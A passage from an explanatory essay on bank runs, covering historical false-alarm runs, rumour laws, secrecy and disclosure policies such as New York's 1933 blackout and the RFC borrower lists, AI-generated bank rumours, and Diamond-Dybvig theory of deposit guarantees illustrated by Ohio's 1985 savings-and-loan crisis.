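Runs more often ended in bank failure after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opened in 1914. Among banks of all kinds, 35% of runs ended in failure from 1863 to 1913, 60% from 1914 to 1928, and 63% from 1929 to early March 1933. Correia and colleagues offer two explanations. The Federal Reserve's lending may have prevented many runs on sound banks, leaving mostly runs on bad ones. Or its arrival may have weakened the private arrangements that had helped sound banks survive. The figures are consistent with both explanations, which have nearly opposite policy lessons.

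### Fifty-three false alarms

Most runs followed some real trouble, at the bank or elsewhere. To get closer to runs caused by expectations alone, the researchers looked for runs on national banks in which newspapers named a specific piece of misinformation or confusion as the cause and said it was false. They excluded runs that newspapers attributed only to vague "rumors," and runs that followed losses at the bank, trouble at other banks, a general panic or a local slump. They found 53 cases, about 4% of the runs on national banks, and checked them by hand.

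In 1873, newspapers reported that the First National Bank of Minneapolis had suspended, because they confused it with the First National Bank of Memphis. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered at the Merchants National Bank to watch a famous boxer deposit his money. Passers-by thought the crowd was there to withdraw deposits, and they started a run.

Only 11% of these false alarms, or about six, ended in the bank's failure, compared with 40% of other runs. None of the banks in the strongest third by balance sheet failed. Correia and colleagues report that the banks that did fail had hidden losses. For example, a newspaper blamed a "false rumor" for the 1924 run on the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico, but the depositors who acted on it were right to withdraw their money, even if the rumour was false in its details. When the bank closed, examiners classed all its assets as doubtful,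 and depositors eventually recovered 29% of their money.

This is the most direct historical test of the self-fulfilling story, and the results count against it, but the sample has only 53 banks. Given the standard error that Correia and colleagues report, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. Their figures imply that only about 11 of the 53 banks were in the strongest third. Even if a false alarm ruined one strong bank in ten, a sample of 11 would contain no failures about three times in ten.

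Newspaper coverage may bias the results in either direction. Papers paid less attention to small banks, and especially to runs that small banks survived, which would make runs look more likely to end in failure than they were. The results are similar for large banks alone, so this is probably not a serious problem for the main comparison.

For false alarms, the opposite bias seems more worrying, because the list may leave out false rumours that brought down banks. A reporter could safely call a rumour false if the bank was still open a week later, but if the bank had closed, its failure might seem to prove the rumour true, as Merton observed.

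A strong objection to the finding itself is that these banks had protections in place when they faced false alarms. They could suspend payments, borrow from other banks or ask a clearing house to vouch for them. In the example above, suspension alone saves about four-fifths of the vulnerable range. We would expect a low failure rate whether sound banks were naturally safe or were vulnerable but protected by these arrangements. The 53 cases cannot show what would have happened without them.

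### Effects on the bank and its city

Even at banks that survived a run, deposits fell on average by about 7.5% of the bank's earlier assets and stayed low for years. Banks that had suspended lost about twice as much, perhaps because their runs were worse or because customers never trusted them again after they closed. After a false alarm, deposits fell by about 5% and recovered within two years, but lending was still about 5% lower after three years.

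After a run on a weak national bank, total national-bank deposits and loans in its city fell by more than 20%, while a run on a strong one had no clear effect. If the bank failed, the city's deposits fell by about 30% and its loans by 40%. These losses were large partly because restrictions on branches and takeovers made it hard for another bank to take its place.

To measure the effect of runs on industry, Correia and colleagues used the business journal *Bradstreet's*, which described conditions in 30 major cities from 1917 to 1935 in words such as "dull", "fair" and "active". They turned these descriptions into a weekly index of manufacturing. The index fell by the equivalent of about 5% in the year after a run on a weak bank, but did not fall after a run on a strong one.

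The researchers acknowledge that a slump could have caused both the run and the fall in output. False alarms avoid this problem because they had nothing to do with the local economy. They had no significant effect on a city's deposits or lending, although the estimates for lending are imprecise. Depositors who left one bank moved their money to another in the same city.

That would not work in a general panic, when people distrust every bank and take their money home. The false alarms exclude such panics by design, so we cannot learn from them how much harm a general panic would do if it began with a mistake. In 1873, banks in many large cities suspended payments for about 40 days. Credit in Chicago shrank sharply, even though some of the suspended banks there were sound and soon reopened. The panic had begun with real losses on railroads, but depositors at sound banks that suspended could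 not get at their money either.

### Predicting a run and predicting a failure

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a forecast that everyone will withdraw is also a forecast that the bank will fail. Historically, however, a false newspaper report of trouble at a sound bank could cause a run, but the bank usually survived.

Correia and colleagues conclude that their findings "lend little support" to the view that small shocks cause large jumps to bad equilibria. This conclusion seems right for single banks with the protections of the time. A false forecast could start a run, but the run rarely destroyed a sound bank and did little measurable harm to the surrounding city. The claim that forecasts alone cause disasters is therefore much too strong for American banking before 1934. The evidence is weaker for banks without those protections and for panics that spread to every bank at once.

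A forecast could still determine when a weak bank failed, and an insolvent bank may lose more money the longer it stays open. The rumour in Clovis closed one such bank. If somebody had suppressed the rumour, the bank would have stayed open a little longer with the same bad loans, and some customers would have kept depositing money there.

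## Trying to control what is said about banks

Before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, American bankers and officials often tried to stop runs by controlling what people heard. They had people prosecuted for spreading rumours, appealed to hoarders' patriotism, withheld banks' accounts from the public and kept emergency loans secret. Of these methods, the evidence is strongest for secrecy, although it also kept true warnings from depositors.

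### Rumour laws

After the panic of 1907, the American Bankers Association promoted a model law against false statements that damaged a bank's standing, and many states adopted such a law. In Texas, it is still a felony to knowingly spread an untrue and derogatory statement about a bank's finances. California had a similar law until 2012, when a state appeals court held it unconstitutional in a case about a man's Craigslist posts criticising Summit Bank.

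The number of runs these laws prevented is hard to estimate, because rumours that people were afraid to repeat left no record. The laws did not prevent the roughly 9,100 bank suspensions that the FDIC counts from 1930 to 1933, but many of those banks had bad loans, which a law against rumours could not fix.

The laws also could not cover many causes of false alarms. The newspapers that confused two First National Banks in 1873 had made an honest mistake, and the crowd that gathered to watch a boxer make a deposit in 1910 had said nothing about the bank. In February 1933, Rudolf Hecht of the Hibernia Bank in New Orleans blamed a run on Hamilton Fish, a congressman who had publicly criticised him. Fish replied that nothing he had said reflected on the bank, according to a newspaper report reproduced in *Hibernia Bank (New Orleans, LA)*. Depositors may well have taken criticism of the bank's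 head as a warning about the bank, but a prosecutor would have struggled to find a false statement about its solvency.

### Hoover's campaign against hoarding

In February 1932, President Herbert Hoover urged Americans to stop keeping cash at home. He estimated that they had hoarded more than a billion dollars, and asked Frank Knox, a Chicago newspaper publisher, to lead a national campaign to bring the money back.

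Bank failures fell over the following months, but the campaign may have contributed little. A new federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), had begun lending to banks on 2 February, and a law passed on 27 February let banks borrow from the Federal Reserve against more of their assets. The improvement did not last. The FDIC's history records a large increase in currency holdings the next winter, partly because people expected more states to close their banks.

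Hoover was asking people to take a risk for the benefit of others. Anyone who had withdrawn money for fear of being last in the queue still had that fear after the speech. The appeal may even have increased the fear, since Hoover's announcement that the public had hoarded a billion dollars also showed each depositor that many others were afraid.

### Hiding the weak among the strong

New York's clearing house had a more promising method. In normal times it published figures for each member bank, but in some panics it replaced them with a single balance sheet for all members. Gary Gorton and Ellis Tallman describe the practice in *Fighting Financial Crises* (2018). The clearing house also inspected troubled members privately and issued loan certificates, guaranteed by all members, that banks could use to pay one another.

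To see how this could help, suppose ten banks like the one in the previous section each still owe 80 after a run has taken their cash. At eight of them, a receiver would get 84 for the loans, 4 more than the bank owes. At the other two, the loans would pay 90 if held to maturity, but a receiver would get only 72 for them, 8 less than the bank owes.

If depositors can see each bank's figures, they have reason to run on the two weaker banks, even though both are solvent. If they cannot tell the banks apart, each depositor has a one-in-five chance of being in a weaker bank, where they could lose 10% of what they are owed in a run. Some people might ignore the expected loss of 2%. But a run is still possible, and depositors at the eight stronger banks now have a reason to worry too.

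If the ten banks fully guarantee one another, the danger goes away. The stronger banks have 32 to spare and the weaker ones are short by only 16, so everyone gets paid even if all ten banks close. With four weak banks instead of two, the shortfall would be 32 and the surplus only 24, and a run could bring down the whole group. Clearing houses never gave depositors a full guarantee, but their certificates were a step towards one, so the most effective part of their policy may have been closer to insurance than to censorship.

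Dighe reports in a review of Gorton and Tallman's book that they still recommend suppressing information about individual banks in a crisis, along with lending heavily to banks in need. The history makes a reasonable case for doing both, but it cannot show how much suppressing information contributed, because the clearing house was inspecting banks and lending to them at the same time.

### New York's two-year blackout

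New York State provided a better test in 1933. President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country that March, and federal and state regulators did not require banks to publish accounts that month. The federal regulator of national banks then resumed the requirement, but New York's regulator, which thought depositors were still "panic-stricken", excused state-chartered banks from it until 1935. As a result, depositors could often choose between a bank that published its accounts in the local paper and another in the same town that did not.

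Anderson and Copeland (2020), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, compared deposits at the two kinds of bank from 1931 to 1935. They got figures for the silent banks from a directory that Rand McNally sold to bankers, which few ordinary depositors would have seen. They left out New York City and other financial centres so that the banks would be similar. Deposits at both kinds had moved together before 1933.

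Deposits fell at both kinds of bank in 1933, but the silent banks ended up with about 4% more than if their deposits had followed the same path as the national banks'. Access to Federal Reserve loans did not explain the gap, since the gap appeared both at state banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve and at those that did not. Neighbouring New Jersey had no similar gap, so a federal reform is less likely to have been responsible.

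This is the best evidence that withholding information can slow withdrawals. The policy was also attractive in practice because it needed only an order from the regulator and no insurance fund. But 4% may overstate the benefit to the banking system. If some depositors moved their money from a national bank to a nearby state bank that withheld information, the comparison counts the transfer twice, once as the national bank's loss and once as the state bank's gain.

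The gap disappeared in 1934. Anderson and Copeland attribute this to federal deposit insurance, which began that January and gave most depositors at these banks little reason to care about published accounts. Their explanation is plausible, but the panic was also fading by then, which would have made secrecy less valuable even without insurance.

### The clerk who published the list

The RFC at first kept its borrowers' names secret, and even used codes in its messages to banks. In July 1932, Congress required it to submit monthly reports naming new borrowers. Hoover had considered vetoing the bill, but the Senate majority leader assured him that the names would stay private unless Congress approved their release. On 22 August, South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released the first report anyway, and the *New York Times* printed it. He released four more lists by the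 end of January 1933. The FDIC's history says that Congress ordered the disclosure, but *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017) says that Trimble acted on his own while Congress was away.

Economists would normally learn little from comparing banks that took emergency loans with banks that did not, because the borrowers were probably weaker to begin with. Trimble's first list allowed a fairer comparison because it named only banks whose loans the RFC had approved between 21 and 31 July, the only period for which he had a report. A bank whose loan the RFC approved on 20 July had also asked for help, but its depositors did not find out that August.

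Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, compared borrowers named on the partial lists with unnamed ones and found that depositors withdrew more from the named banks. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, cites a 2015 working paper in which Anbil estimated that being named reduced a bank's ratio of deposits to assets by 5–7%.

That figure measures the fall in the ratio of deposits to assets, not the share of deposits lost. For example, a 6% fall takes a bank's deposits from 65% of its assets to about 61%. If the bank replaced the lost deposits with other borrowing, its assets stayed the same and it lost about 6% of its deposits. If it paid depositors by running down its assets, deposits and assets both shrank, and it lost about 15% of its deposits.

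An earlier version of Anbil's study, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), also reports that the effect faded for banks on the earlier lists once later lists named others. Depositors may have worried less about a bank's loan when they saw how many other banks had one.

### Banks that stopped asking for help

Publication also discouraged banks from borrowing. Vossmeyer counted requests to the RFC from banks in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee:

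| Period | All requests per day | Requests per day from new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the names came out | 4.71 | 3.45 |
| After the names came out, before the FDIC | 4.03 | 0.60 |
| After the FDIC began | 4.65 | 1.23 |

Existing borrowers kept coming back, but almost no new ones applied. Vossmeyer estimates that publication raised the chance of a day with no new applicants by 23 percentage points. The RFC was no more likely to reject applications than before, so fear of rejection does not explain the drop.

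The raw drop probably exaggerates the effect, though, because a bank can be a new applicant only once, and many of those most in need would have applied in the RFC's first months. Vossmeyer attributes the later recovery to deposit insurance making banks willing to bear the stigma, but by then the RFC could also buy shares in banks, which gave them another reason to apply.

Banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve could borrow from it in secret instead. Anbil and Vossmeyer, in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, studied national banks in the Federal Reserve's Atlanta district. Among those not named in the leak, 88 afterwards borrowed only from the Federal Reserve, while 44 still went to the RFC. The two groups looked similar at the end of 1931, but two years later the ratio of Treasury securities to deposits was 12 percentage points lower at the banks that had stayed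 with the RFC.

Anbil and Vossmeyer conclude that the stronger banks left and the weaker ones stayed. If so, depositors' reaction to the lists made them a more accurate warning. Depositors treated an RFC loan as a sign of weakness, so banks that could avoid one did, which left weaker banks on the lists. But the low Treasury holdings were measured after the loans and may partly reflect what happened to the banks later.

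### Did the lists cause the panic of 1933?

Atlee Pomerene, who chaired the RFC, called publication "the most damnable and vicious thing that was ever done". Several historians have blamed it for the national panic of early 1933.

Butkiewicz, in *The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the gold standard, and the banking panic*, disagrees. He tested whether more banks suspended payments in states where the lists had named a larger share of banks. He found that publication did increase failures, but only by a few compared with the number of banks named, and that it did not start the final crisis. He cites an earlier study by Richard Keehn and Gene Smiley, who matched the lists against failed banks and found 264 suspensions in which publication may have played a part. According to Vossmeyer, Joseph Mason found in 2001 that publication had positive effects.

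The immediate aftermath gives the doubters some support. Bank failures and hoarding both fell in September 1932, according to a Federal Reserve report summarised in the Otago Daily Times' *Fewer Bank Failures* (1932). But the August list covered only about ten days of loans, as Butkiewicz points out, so it could not have done much damage nationally. The lists very probably hurt many of the banks they named, but the evidence that they brought down the whole system is much weaker.

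### What depositors infer from silence

Depositors can draw conclusions from a bank's or an official's silence. Suppose four banks have loans worth 105, 95, 85 and 75, and none publishes its accounts. Depositors who know only the average value each bank's loans at 90. The best bank gains by publishing, which lowers the average for the others to 85. The second-best then gains by publishing too, and the average falls to 80. Once the third publishes, everyone knows which bank is worst. An information blackout therefore works only if the stronger banks also stay silent, even though they would gain by publishing.

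Officials set off a similar process in March 1933, when they reopened the country's banks in stages. Banks in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank came first, then those in about 250 cities with clearing houses, and then the rest, so a sound bank could reopen late because of its location. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. The stigma of reopening late lasted a decade, although the shift of money between banks had no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered.

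In 2008, the US Treasury tried to avoid singling out weak banks by pressing all the largest ones to take government capital at the same time. The Federal Reserve also withheld the names of its emergency borrowers. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, argued in remarks quoted by the American Economic Association that naming them during the crisis would have undermined the lending. The news company Bloomberg requested the names under freedom-of-information law, and the Federal Reserve eventually had to release them.

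Banks still worry that others will find out they have borrowed from the Federal Reserve. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar report clear evidence of stigma around such borrowing between 2014 and 2024.

### What reassurance is worth

In August 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said the government had no plans to put money into the giant mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government soon began a rescue that grew to $187 billion. R Street's *Do you believe central bank assurances?* uses the case to argue that people learn nothing from official reassurance, because officials have to give it however serious the danger is.

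Officials can make their reassurances more credible only by exposing more insolvent banks. Suppose one bank in ten is insolvent. If officials call every bank sound, a depositor should still put the risk at 10%. If they vouch for every solvent bank but only half of the insolvent ones, the risk at a bank they vouch for falls to about 5%, but depositors can infer that any bank left out is insolvent.

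A statement can reassure depositors even if it tells them nothing about the bank, because it can change what they expect of one another, as the random forecasts did in the laboratory. R Street's argument is too strong if it means that reassurance can never work. But those forecasts stopped reassuring two of the groups after a few had failed, and officials run the same risk each time they vouch for a bank that then closes. Showing evidence is safer. The examiner's certificate in the Second National Bank's windows in 1884 was credible because an examiner could have refused to sign it.

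Depositors who believe a false reassurance can lose a lot of money. Correia and colleagues find that receivers of failed banks historically recovered only about 75% of what the banks owed. Since most of those banks were already weak, many of the rumours and published figures that officials wanted to suppress must have been useful warnings. Someone who opened an account at a failing bank because its finances were secret could expect to lose about a quarter of their deposit. Secrecy can still be worth these losses if it gives a solvent bank time to recover, but a regulator has to know which banks are solvent, and that is often unclear in a panic.

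### Rumours written by AI

AI has made bank rumours cheaper to produce. In early 2025, two British organisations, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, used AI to create false news stories and memes suggesting that deposits at a bank were not safe, and showed them to British bank customers. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% somewhat likely. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million of deposits.

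The £1 million is an estimate that combines the survey answers with average account balances and advertising costs. No deposits moved in this test, so the estimate assumes that people would do roughly what they said. Moving a bank account takes more effort than answering a survey, and people who see a rumour outside a survey may ignore it or check it first. By contrast, the studies of false alarms before 1934, the RFC lists and New York's blackout measured money that depositors actually moved, and the average effects ranged from a few per cent to perhaps 15% of deposits.

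An online rumour could have larger effects than those, because it can spread in minutes among people who can withdraw by phone. Social media played a part in the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. But a run also requires depositors to believe that others are about to withdraw. Thousands of messages tailored to individual readers might create that belief less effectively than one headline that everybody sees, unless the messages also suggest that many depositors have already started to withdraw.

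Controlling such rumours would be harder now than in 1907. A prosecutor would have to find an anonymous author, perhaps abroad, and prove that the author knew the story was false. A social media company could remove the posts faster, but it would first have to decide whether they were false, and a bank in real trouble would have an incentive to claim that true reports were false.

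## How a guarantee removes the run equilibrium

Patient depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model run because waiting pays less as more people withdraw. A guarantee stops withdrawals from reducing what those who wait receive. The same example bank has 100 depositors, 25 of them impatient, and promises each depositor 1.28 for withdrawing early or 1.813 for waiting. If someone rich enough to be believed promises to make up whatever the bank cannot pay, depositors who wait receive 1.813 however many others withdraw.

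| Share withdrawing at date 1 | Payoff to waiting, no guarantee | Payoff to waiting, with guarantee | What the guarantor would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 1.81 | 18.7 |
| 60% | 1.16 | 1.81 | 26.1 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 1.81 | 37.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.81 | 28 |

If 75% of depositors withdraw early, the bank pays them 96 units, and the 4 it has left grow to 8. It owes 45.3 to the 25 who waited, so the guarantor would have to pay the remaining 37.3.

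With the guarantee, a patient depositor gets 1.81 by waiting and 1.28 by withdrawing, whatever the others do. Waiting is therefore what economists call a dominant strategy. The depositor no longer needs to predict what the others will do, but still has to judge whether the guarantor will pay.

With the guarantee, 25% of depositors withdraw whatever share the newspaper predicts, so the graph of outcome against forecast is flat and meets the diagonal only at 25%. A forecast that everyone will withdraw would be wrong by 75 percentage points, and editors who corrected it to match the outcome would print 25% next time. To be accurate, they only have to estimate how many depositors need cash.

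### Where the money comes from

The rich outsider is a simplifying assumption. Everyone in the model is a depositor, and if all 100 withdraw, the bank owes 128 units but has only 100. Diamond explains that the guarantor then has to take something back from the people who withdrew. A government can do this by taxing them afterward, but a bank that pays in order of arrival cannot.

Diamond and Dybvig state in their Proposition 2 that deposit insurance, paid for by the right tax, produces the best possible sharing of risk as the only equilibrium, even if nobody knows beforehand how many depositors will be impatient. Every depositor has a dominant strategy, meaning that their best choice does not depend on what other depositors do.

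Suppose the impatient share can be anything from 25% to 60%. The best early payment falls as more people need it, from 1.28 at 25% to 1.13 at 60% by the earlier formula for r1. The bank promises 1.28 regardless. The government sees what share f has asked to withdraw, then taxes withdrawals so that each person keeps the best payment for that f. If f is above 60%, some patient people must be running, and the tax leaves everyone who withdrew with 1. Any tax revenue the bank does not need for withdrawals stays invested for those who wait.

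| Share withdrawing | Tax on withdrawals | Withdrawers keep | Those who wait get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| 40% | 5.2% | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| 60% | 11.5% | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 21.9% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 21.9% | 1.00 | 2.00 for anyone who did wait |

Waiting pays more in every row, so patient people wait and the last two rows never happen.

Strictly speaking, this scheme does not guarantee the 1.28. McCulloch and Yu (1998), in *Government Deposit Insurance and the Diamond-Dybvig Model*, object that the tax replaces the promised return with something else. They are right, and their objection helps to show why the scheme works. It prevents a run by ensuring that people cannot withdraw early at the expense of those who stay.

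### A promise that may cost nothing

If the number of impatient people is known and the bank's investments are safe, the government never has to pay. Everybody believes the promise, so nobody runs and there is no shortfall. Diamond and Dybvig point out that even a very damaging tax could back the guarantee, since the government would never levy it. A private insurer cannot tax, so it has to hold reserves. To back this one bank in full, it would need nearly 40 units for every 100 deposited, and if it kept them in cash, they would not finance long-term investments.

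The guarantee starts to cost money when the number of impatient people varies, as the 40% and 60% rows show. It costs more if the investments are risky. Suppose they grow by half instead of doubling. The patient depositors still stay, and the bank's remaining 68 units grow to 102, but it owes 136. The guarantor has to pay 34 although nobody ran. If that happened one year in 50, the average cost would be 0.68 a year for every 100 deposited, and it could rise if banks took more risk because the guarantor bears the losses. A newspaper could still correctly predict that this bank would fail, but the prediction would no longer cause the failure.

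Diamond and Dybvig describe the government's role as providing "an institution to prevent a bad equilibrium" rather than a policy "to move an existing equilibrium". Cutting the early payment from 1.28 to 1.20 would move the existing equilibrium, because impatient depositors would get less every year, even without a run. The guarantee removes the run equilibrium and leaves the good one unchanged. Diamond and Dybvig compare it to the enforcement of contracts, which makes it possible for people to do business but leaves the choice of business to them.

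The description fits the simplest case very well but real banking less well. When investments are risky, somebody has to pay for the guarantee in ordinary years, and the guarantee may lead the bank to choose different loans, so the good equilibrium changes too.

### Closing the window

A bank can also stop a run by itself, by announcing that it will pay the first 25 people who ask at date 1 and then close the window until date 2. Those who wait are then sure of 1.813, so waiting is again a dominant strategy and the forecast map is flat. Diamond and Dybvig show that any stopping point between 25% and the tipping point of 56.25% would prevent a run. In an essay on the model, the Cato Institute correctly argues that the basic version therefore gives no reason for government insurance, a conclusion that Diamond and Dybvig's own analysis implies.

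Diamond and Dybvig's case for deposit insurance depends on uncertainty about how many depositors will need cash early. If 60 out of 100 turn out to need it, a bank that closes after 25 withdrawals turns away 35 people who have no use for money later. But the bank can't stay open for all 60, because after more than 56 withdrawals, waiting pays less than withdrawing and a run is possible again.

Depositors may also doubt that the bank will suspend withdrawals in time. Diamond notes that the decision to suspend was usually the bank's. Dybvig thinks the policy may even start a run, since people who expect a suspension have a reason to withdraw before it happens.

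### A lender who can refuse

A central bank could lend to the bank instead. If all 100 depositors withdraw, the bank stops 32 units of investment as usual and borrows the other 96 it needs. Its remaining 68 units grow to 136, which is enough to repay the loan with interest. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that such lending can do the same job as insurance if the bank's investments are safe.

When banks' investments are risky, the central bank has to decide which banks to save. If it always lends, banks have less reason to be careful. If it keeps the right to refuse, depositors have to guess what it will do, which makes runs possible again. For a patient depositor who expects all the others to run, waiting pays 1.81 and withdrawing pays 1.28 if the central bank lends. If it refuses, waiting pays nothing and withdrawing pays 1 on average. A depositor who cares only about the average payoff would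 join the run unless they put the chance of a loan above about 65%, and a cautious one would need a higher chance. A forecast that the central bank will refuse to lend could therefore start a run on a bank that it would have saved.

Diamond and Dybvig blame the Federal Reserve for lending too little to troubled banks in the 1930s, when it had the power to lend more. They prefer insurance to such lending because it binds the insurer in advance, and because the insurer can pay the depositors and still punish the bank's owners and managers. Dybvig adds that depositors may reasonably doubt an insurer too, though they are more likely to doubt that it has enough money than that it is willing to pay.

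### Guaranteeing a telephone network

The same kind of guarantee can work outside banking. In a paper also published in 1983, Dybvig and Chester Spatt studied technologies, such as the telephone, that are worth having only if other people have them. If everyone expects nobody else to buy a phone, nobody buys one. They proposed guaranteeing a minimum number of users.

Suppose a phone costs $30, and each of 100 people values it at $1 for every other user. If everyone buys one, each person gains $69, but a lone buyer loses $30. Now suppose a sponsor promises to pay each buyer $1 for every other user short of 50. Each buyer is then sure of at least $50 in value and compensation, so everyone buys a phone and the sponsor pays nothing. Dybvig contrasts this guarantee with Jeffrey Rohlfs's earlier proposal to give early adopters a discount. In this example, giving phones to the first 31 people would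 persuade everyone else to buy one, but it would cost the sponsor $930.

The sponsor has to be right about the technology. Like a deposit insurer, it can safely make its promise only when the outcome it is trying to bring about really is good. If people value the phone at only 20 cents per user, it is not worth $30 even when everyone has one. About 25 people would still buy it for the compensation, and the sponsor would owe them roughly $650.

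### What makes the promise believable

A guarantee needs enough money behind it to pay in the worst case. It must cover enough depositors that the rest cannot reach the tipping point by themselves. Covering 60 of the 100 depositors in the example would do this, but banks with many uninsured deposits do not have this protection. The guarantee must pay quickly enough to help depositors who need cash immediately. The guarantor must also have no discretion to refuse, or depositors will try to predict its decision as they would a central bank's.

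A guarantee in Ohio failed on most of these counts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Annual Report 1985* (1985) describes the Ohio Deposit Guarantee Fund, a private fund that insured 70 savings and loan associations, which took deposits much as banks did. The fund promised full coverage, and its emblem carried the words "All deposits guaranteed in full", but it had $130 million to back about $4.3 billion of deposits. Its largest member, Home State Savings Bank of Cincinnati, held $672 million of those deposits.

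Home State had more than doubled its assets in 18 months, largely through deals with the Florida securities dealer E.S.M., according to Time's *Putting a Stop to a Stampede*. E.S.M. closed on 4 March 1985, leaving Home State with potential losses of about $145 million, more than its own capital and the whole fund combined. Depositors withdrew $154 million that week, nearly a quarter of the deposits the fund insured there. Home State did not reopen after Friday 8 March.

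The depositors at Home State were right to leave. The runs that followed at other associations were closer to the model. The other 68 associations (not counting a Home State affiliate) had no part in Home State's losses, but their deposit insurer now had no money. The seven worst-affected associations around Cincinnati lost $6 million in deposits on Monday, $13 million on Tuesday, $23 million on Wednesday and $60 million on Thursday.

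The fund also weakened the associations it was supposed to protect. Each had paid in 2% of its insured deposits and counted the payment as an asset. Nine of the 68 turned out to have been insolvent already, and losing the 2% made another seven insolvent. A mutual guarantee can shift losses among its members, but it cannot absorb a loss larger than their combined resources.

On Wednesday, the state authorised a new fund, with about $40 million from the associations and a $50 million state loan. That came to 2.5% of the deposits it was meant to cover, and officials would not promise outright to repay depositors. Ohio's constitution barred the state from using tax receipts to repay them, so it lacked the power that Proposition 2 depends on. At dawn on Friday, Governor Richard Celeste ordered all the associations to close. Two in eastern Ohio had seen no unusual withdrawals until then. They opened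 anyway, had runs that morning and closed by early afternoon.

Lending had not stopped the runs either. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland delivered cash to Home State's offices 174 times in three days and was prepared to lend much more than the roughly $45 million it eventually lent. But it offered cash against good collateral and did not promise that depositors would be repaid. It also had no financial information on Home State, which had never borrowed from it, according to its *Federal Reserve's Response to the Problems Experienced by ODGF Thrifts* (1985).

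The fear subsided after 20 March, when a new state law required associations to have federal insurance or an equivalent to reopen fully, and state leaders assured the public that the associations were sound or would be made sound. By 25 March, 59 of the 68 were open for at least limited withdrawals, and there was little sign of panic apart from some long queues in the first day or two. Home State's customers lost no money, but they couldn't withdraw it until 14 June, so for three months the guarantee "in full" didn't help them pay their bills.

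The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found no material effect on deposits at federally insured institutions in Ohio during those two weeks in March. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of federal insurance, because those institutions had not lost 2% of their deposits in a failed fund. The calm at the reopened associations is better evidence, since they had largely the same loans and customers as before. But examiners had checked many of them by then, and the state had committed up to $151 million, so we cannot attribute the calm to federal insurance alone.

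### Can the insurer do what the bank cannot?

The most damaging objection to Proposition 2 came from Neil Wallace, an economist then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A bank in the model has to pay people in order of arrival, before it knows how many more will come. Wallace (1987), in *Communication Barriers in the Diamond-Dybvig Model*, and in an article the following year, asked why the bank has to do this. The natural answer is that people are out of touch with one another and need their money at once. But then the government cannot collect the tax from the first people in the queue, who will have spent their 1.28 by the time it has counted the withdrawals and worked out what they owe. Wallace concluded that the insurance Diamond and Dybvig describe is infeasible.

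McCulloch and Yu argue that if people can wait for the government to work out the tax, they can also wait for the bank. A bank could pay 1 unit immediately and a bonus later the same day, once it had counted the withdrawals. The bonus would be 0.28 if 25 people withdrew, 0.13 if 60 did, and nothing if everyone did. Those who waited until date 2 would always get more, so nobody would run, and there would be no need for a tax or an insurer. If people cannot wait, the government cannot work out the tax in time, so the insurance is impossible.

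This seems to me an unanswerable criticism of the proof, but it depends on everyone in the economy depositing at the same bank.

A real government can tax people who never had money in the bank. If the example bank has 100 depositors in a country of 10,000 people, covering the 28-unit shortfall from a full run would cost each person less than 0.003 units. Taxing outsiders works less well when every bank is in trouble at once, because few outsiders are left. A government that guarantees deposits in its own currency can also create the money, at the risk of inflation.

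### Contracts that stop runs without insurance

Green and Lin (1996), in *Implementing Efficient Allocations in a Model of Financial Intermediation*, showed that a bank could prevent runs and share risk as well as possible even if it had to pay people in order of arrival and did not know how many would need cash. Their bank asks each depositor at date 1 whether they need cash then, and pays less to those who say yes as more people say yes.

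Their argument starts with the last depositor in the queue and works backwards. If that depositor is patient, telling the truth is the best choice, because the money still in the bank will grow. The depositor just ahead expects this and so does best to be truthful too. The same reasoning applies all the way to the front of the queue, so there is no run equilibrium to remove.

It works only if people know roughly where they are in the queue. *Equilibrium Bank Runs* (Peck and Shell, 2003) drops that assumption. It also lets impatient people value money more than patient people do, and assumes that people who do not want cash stay at home, since few would go to a bank just to say they are not withdrawing.

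In the main example, two people deposit 3 units each, investments grow by 5%, and each person has an even chance of being impatient. The best contract pays 3.148 to the first person who withdraws and 2.852 to the second. Someone who waits gets 3.150 if the other person also waits, and 2.994 if the other withdraws. A patient person who expects the other to withdraw does slightly better by joining the queue, because an even chance of 3.148 or 2.852 averages 3. A run is therefore an equilibrium even under the best contract.

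The bank could rule out the run by paying the first person 3.146 instead. Peck and Shell calculate that this is worth doing only if the chance of a run is above about 0.88%. Below that, depositors are better off accepting an occasional run than taking slightly worse terms all the time.

Peck and Shell thus show that runs can remain possible even with clever contracts. In their example, though, the run-proof contract keeps about 99% of the benefit that the bank provides over investing alone. They also find runs in an example with 300 depositors, but the run equilibrium can disappear under other assumptions about how cautious people are. Andolfatto and Nosal (2017), in *Bank panics and scale economies*, describe panics as surprisingly hard to generate in this kind of model once banks can use reasonably flexible contracts.

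The theory therefore gives good reason to think that a guarantee stops runs if depositors believe it, but much weaker reason to think that only a government guarantee can. The case for the government rests more on what banks actually offer. Peck and Shell acknowledge that contracts that base a depositor's payment on how many others have withdrawn do not seem to exist, and suggest that one reason may be the opportunities they would give bankers to cheat. Depositors would have to trust the bank's count. An ordinary deposit pays a fixed sum on demand, which is easy to check and convenient for paying bills but leaves the bank open to runs.

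## What changed in the United States after 1934

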